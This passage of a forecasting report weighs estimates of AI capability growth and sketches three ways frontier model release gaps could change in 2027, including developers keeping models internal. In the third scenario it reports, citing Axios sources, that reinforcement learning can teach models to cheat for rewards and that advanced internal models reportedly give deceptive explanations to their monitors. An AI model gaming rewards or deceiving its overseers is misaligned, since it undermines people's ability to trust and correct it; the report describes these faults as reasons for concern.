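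At the rate Epoch cited in 2025, tenfold every four months, developers would have used up both increases by October 2026. The public index had not slowed by September, but Ord's forecast is for 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. *METR time horizons now 10x year* similarly forecasts that growth in the length of task that models can complete will slow in 2026 or 2027 from tenfold a year, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. METR's tasks are now too short to show clearly whether that has happened.

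*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would remain fast even if nobody found a new method and investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Algorithms improve about 3x a year and hardware about 1.4x, which together multiply effective compute by 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

Both could be right. Epoch's estimates imply that effective compute has been growing about 14-fold a year. If scores rise linearly with its logarithm, 4.2-fold annual growth would raise the index by about 8 points a year, a little over half the present rate. Models would still improve quickly, but a noticeable improvement would take almost twice as long.

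| What happens to progress | Points a year | Time for a 2-point step |
|---|---|---|
| Only algorithms and hardware contribute | 8 | 13 weeks |
| The public trend continues | 15 | 7 weeks |
| The whole industry speeds up 1.9 times, as METR estimates for Anthropic | 28.5 | Just under 4 weeks |

AI Futures Project expects faster progress. Its forecasts centre on the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They made these changes after programming agents improved faster than expected. Their forecasts changed little in the summer update.

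In his simplest calculation, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programming 2 times as fast, that the added speed (the part above 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make programming 20 times as fast. The added speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the summer of 2026, the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys, which are weak evidence, suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

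In the summer, the group also judged that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. It expects an automated coder in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it runs at 60%. After METR's November study of Anthropic, Zvi thought that the speed-up was several months ahead of the scenario. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her argument that easy ideas are disappearing is a reason to doubt that it will, unless AI's contribution grows fast enough to make up for this.

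Past data doesn't clearly favour one of these futures. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, hiding later results to see which curve predicted them best. For the three measures that had accelerated, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for earlier models and a steeper one for reasoning models. Several curves that keep getting steeper did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

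The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that AI progress could plausibly plateau, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically up to 2030. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that continued improvement was more likely than a plateau. They noted that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs, which suggested that developers had more methods to discover.

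The forecasts are of capabilities, and deriving release dates from them requires further assumptions. AI Futures Project now says explicitly that its forecasts assume development as fast as technically feasible. They leave out deliberate slowdowns, so they assume the premise about waits. A company could also build an automated coder, use it internally and never sell it.

### Three courses for 2027

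The gaps might keep shrinking if developers release more small updates. That would require post-training to keep improving existing base models cheaply, and testers to accept comparisons with the previous version instead of testing each release from scratch. The signs would be gains of 1 point or less, several releases with the same knowledge cutoff, and separate launches for different uses of one model. OpenAI already does some of this. It released GPT-6.2 Sol for professional work on 17 November 2026 and began offering a version for everyday conversation six days later, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a report in Portuguese. Counting both as releases would give a six-day gap.

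Alternatively, the gaps could level off while each step gets larger. Every release has some fixed costs, such as testing, documentation and moving customers to the new model. Holding back finished improvements also costs money, because customers can't buy them. A standard formula for managing stock balances the two. If F is the fixed cost of a release, g the number of points gained per year, and v the yearly cost of holding back one point, the cheapest gap is

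√(2F ÷ (v × g))

Suppose a seven-week gap between releases costs least when progress is 15 points a year. If progress doubles to 30 points, the cheapest gap falls only to five weeks, and each step grows from 2 points to 2.8. If the fixed cost of a release also doubles, perhaps because more dangerous models need more testing, the gap stays at seven weeks and the step grows to 4 points. Faster research could therefore leave release dates roughly unchanged. Signs of this would be main releases still about two months apart, gains well above 2 points per release, and more frequent use of new base models, which are expensive to prepare for release and so give developers less reason to release in small steps.

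Finally, the gaps between public releases could lengthen while internal models keep improving. This would happen if developers could finish models faster than they could make them safe to sell, or if they earned more by using their chips for research than by serving customers. Anonymous sources at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some of the faults the sources described are hard to fix with a filter. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for rewards, and the most advanced internal models reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases when Axios published its report.

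Keeping such a model inside the company wouldn't remove the danger, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios. The faults that make a model unfit for customers could also affect the research it helps with.

In this scenario, release dates would be a poor guide to capability. Suppose a developer's internal models improve by 28.5 points a year and it releases nothing for nine months. Its best model would then be about 21 points ahead of its public one, more than the 17 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-6 Astra. A developer whose research had stalled would leave the same nine-month gap. Outsiders could tell the two apart only once the next release showed an unusually large jump, and it would not show one if the developer released a smaller or deliberately weakened version.

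Outsiders would have to look for other signs, such as results from unreleased models. A mathematician used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Exame reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib say they have verified it. One proof is poor evidence of a model's general ability, but it shows that Anthropic had a model beyond the public versions of Claude. Risk reports, embedded evaluators and OpenAI's perplexity chart could show more if the companies let them cover unreleased models.

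The effects of a hold can also take a long time to become public. Rojas notes that Anthropic's delay to pretraining leaves its current products unchanged. The company is also continuing smaller-scale research that will recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Several more Claude models could come out before the delay affects a release.

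Frequent small updates and longer waits for the strongest models seem most likely in early 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. If both companies continue this way, the number of releases could keep rising while the public waits longer for each substantial improvement.
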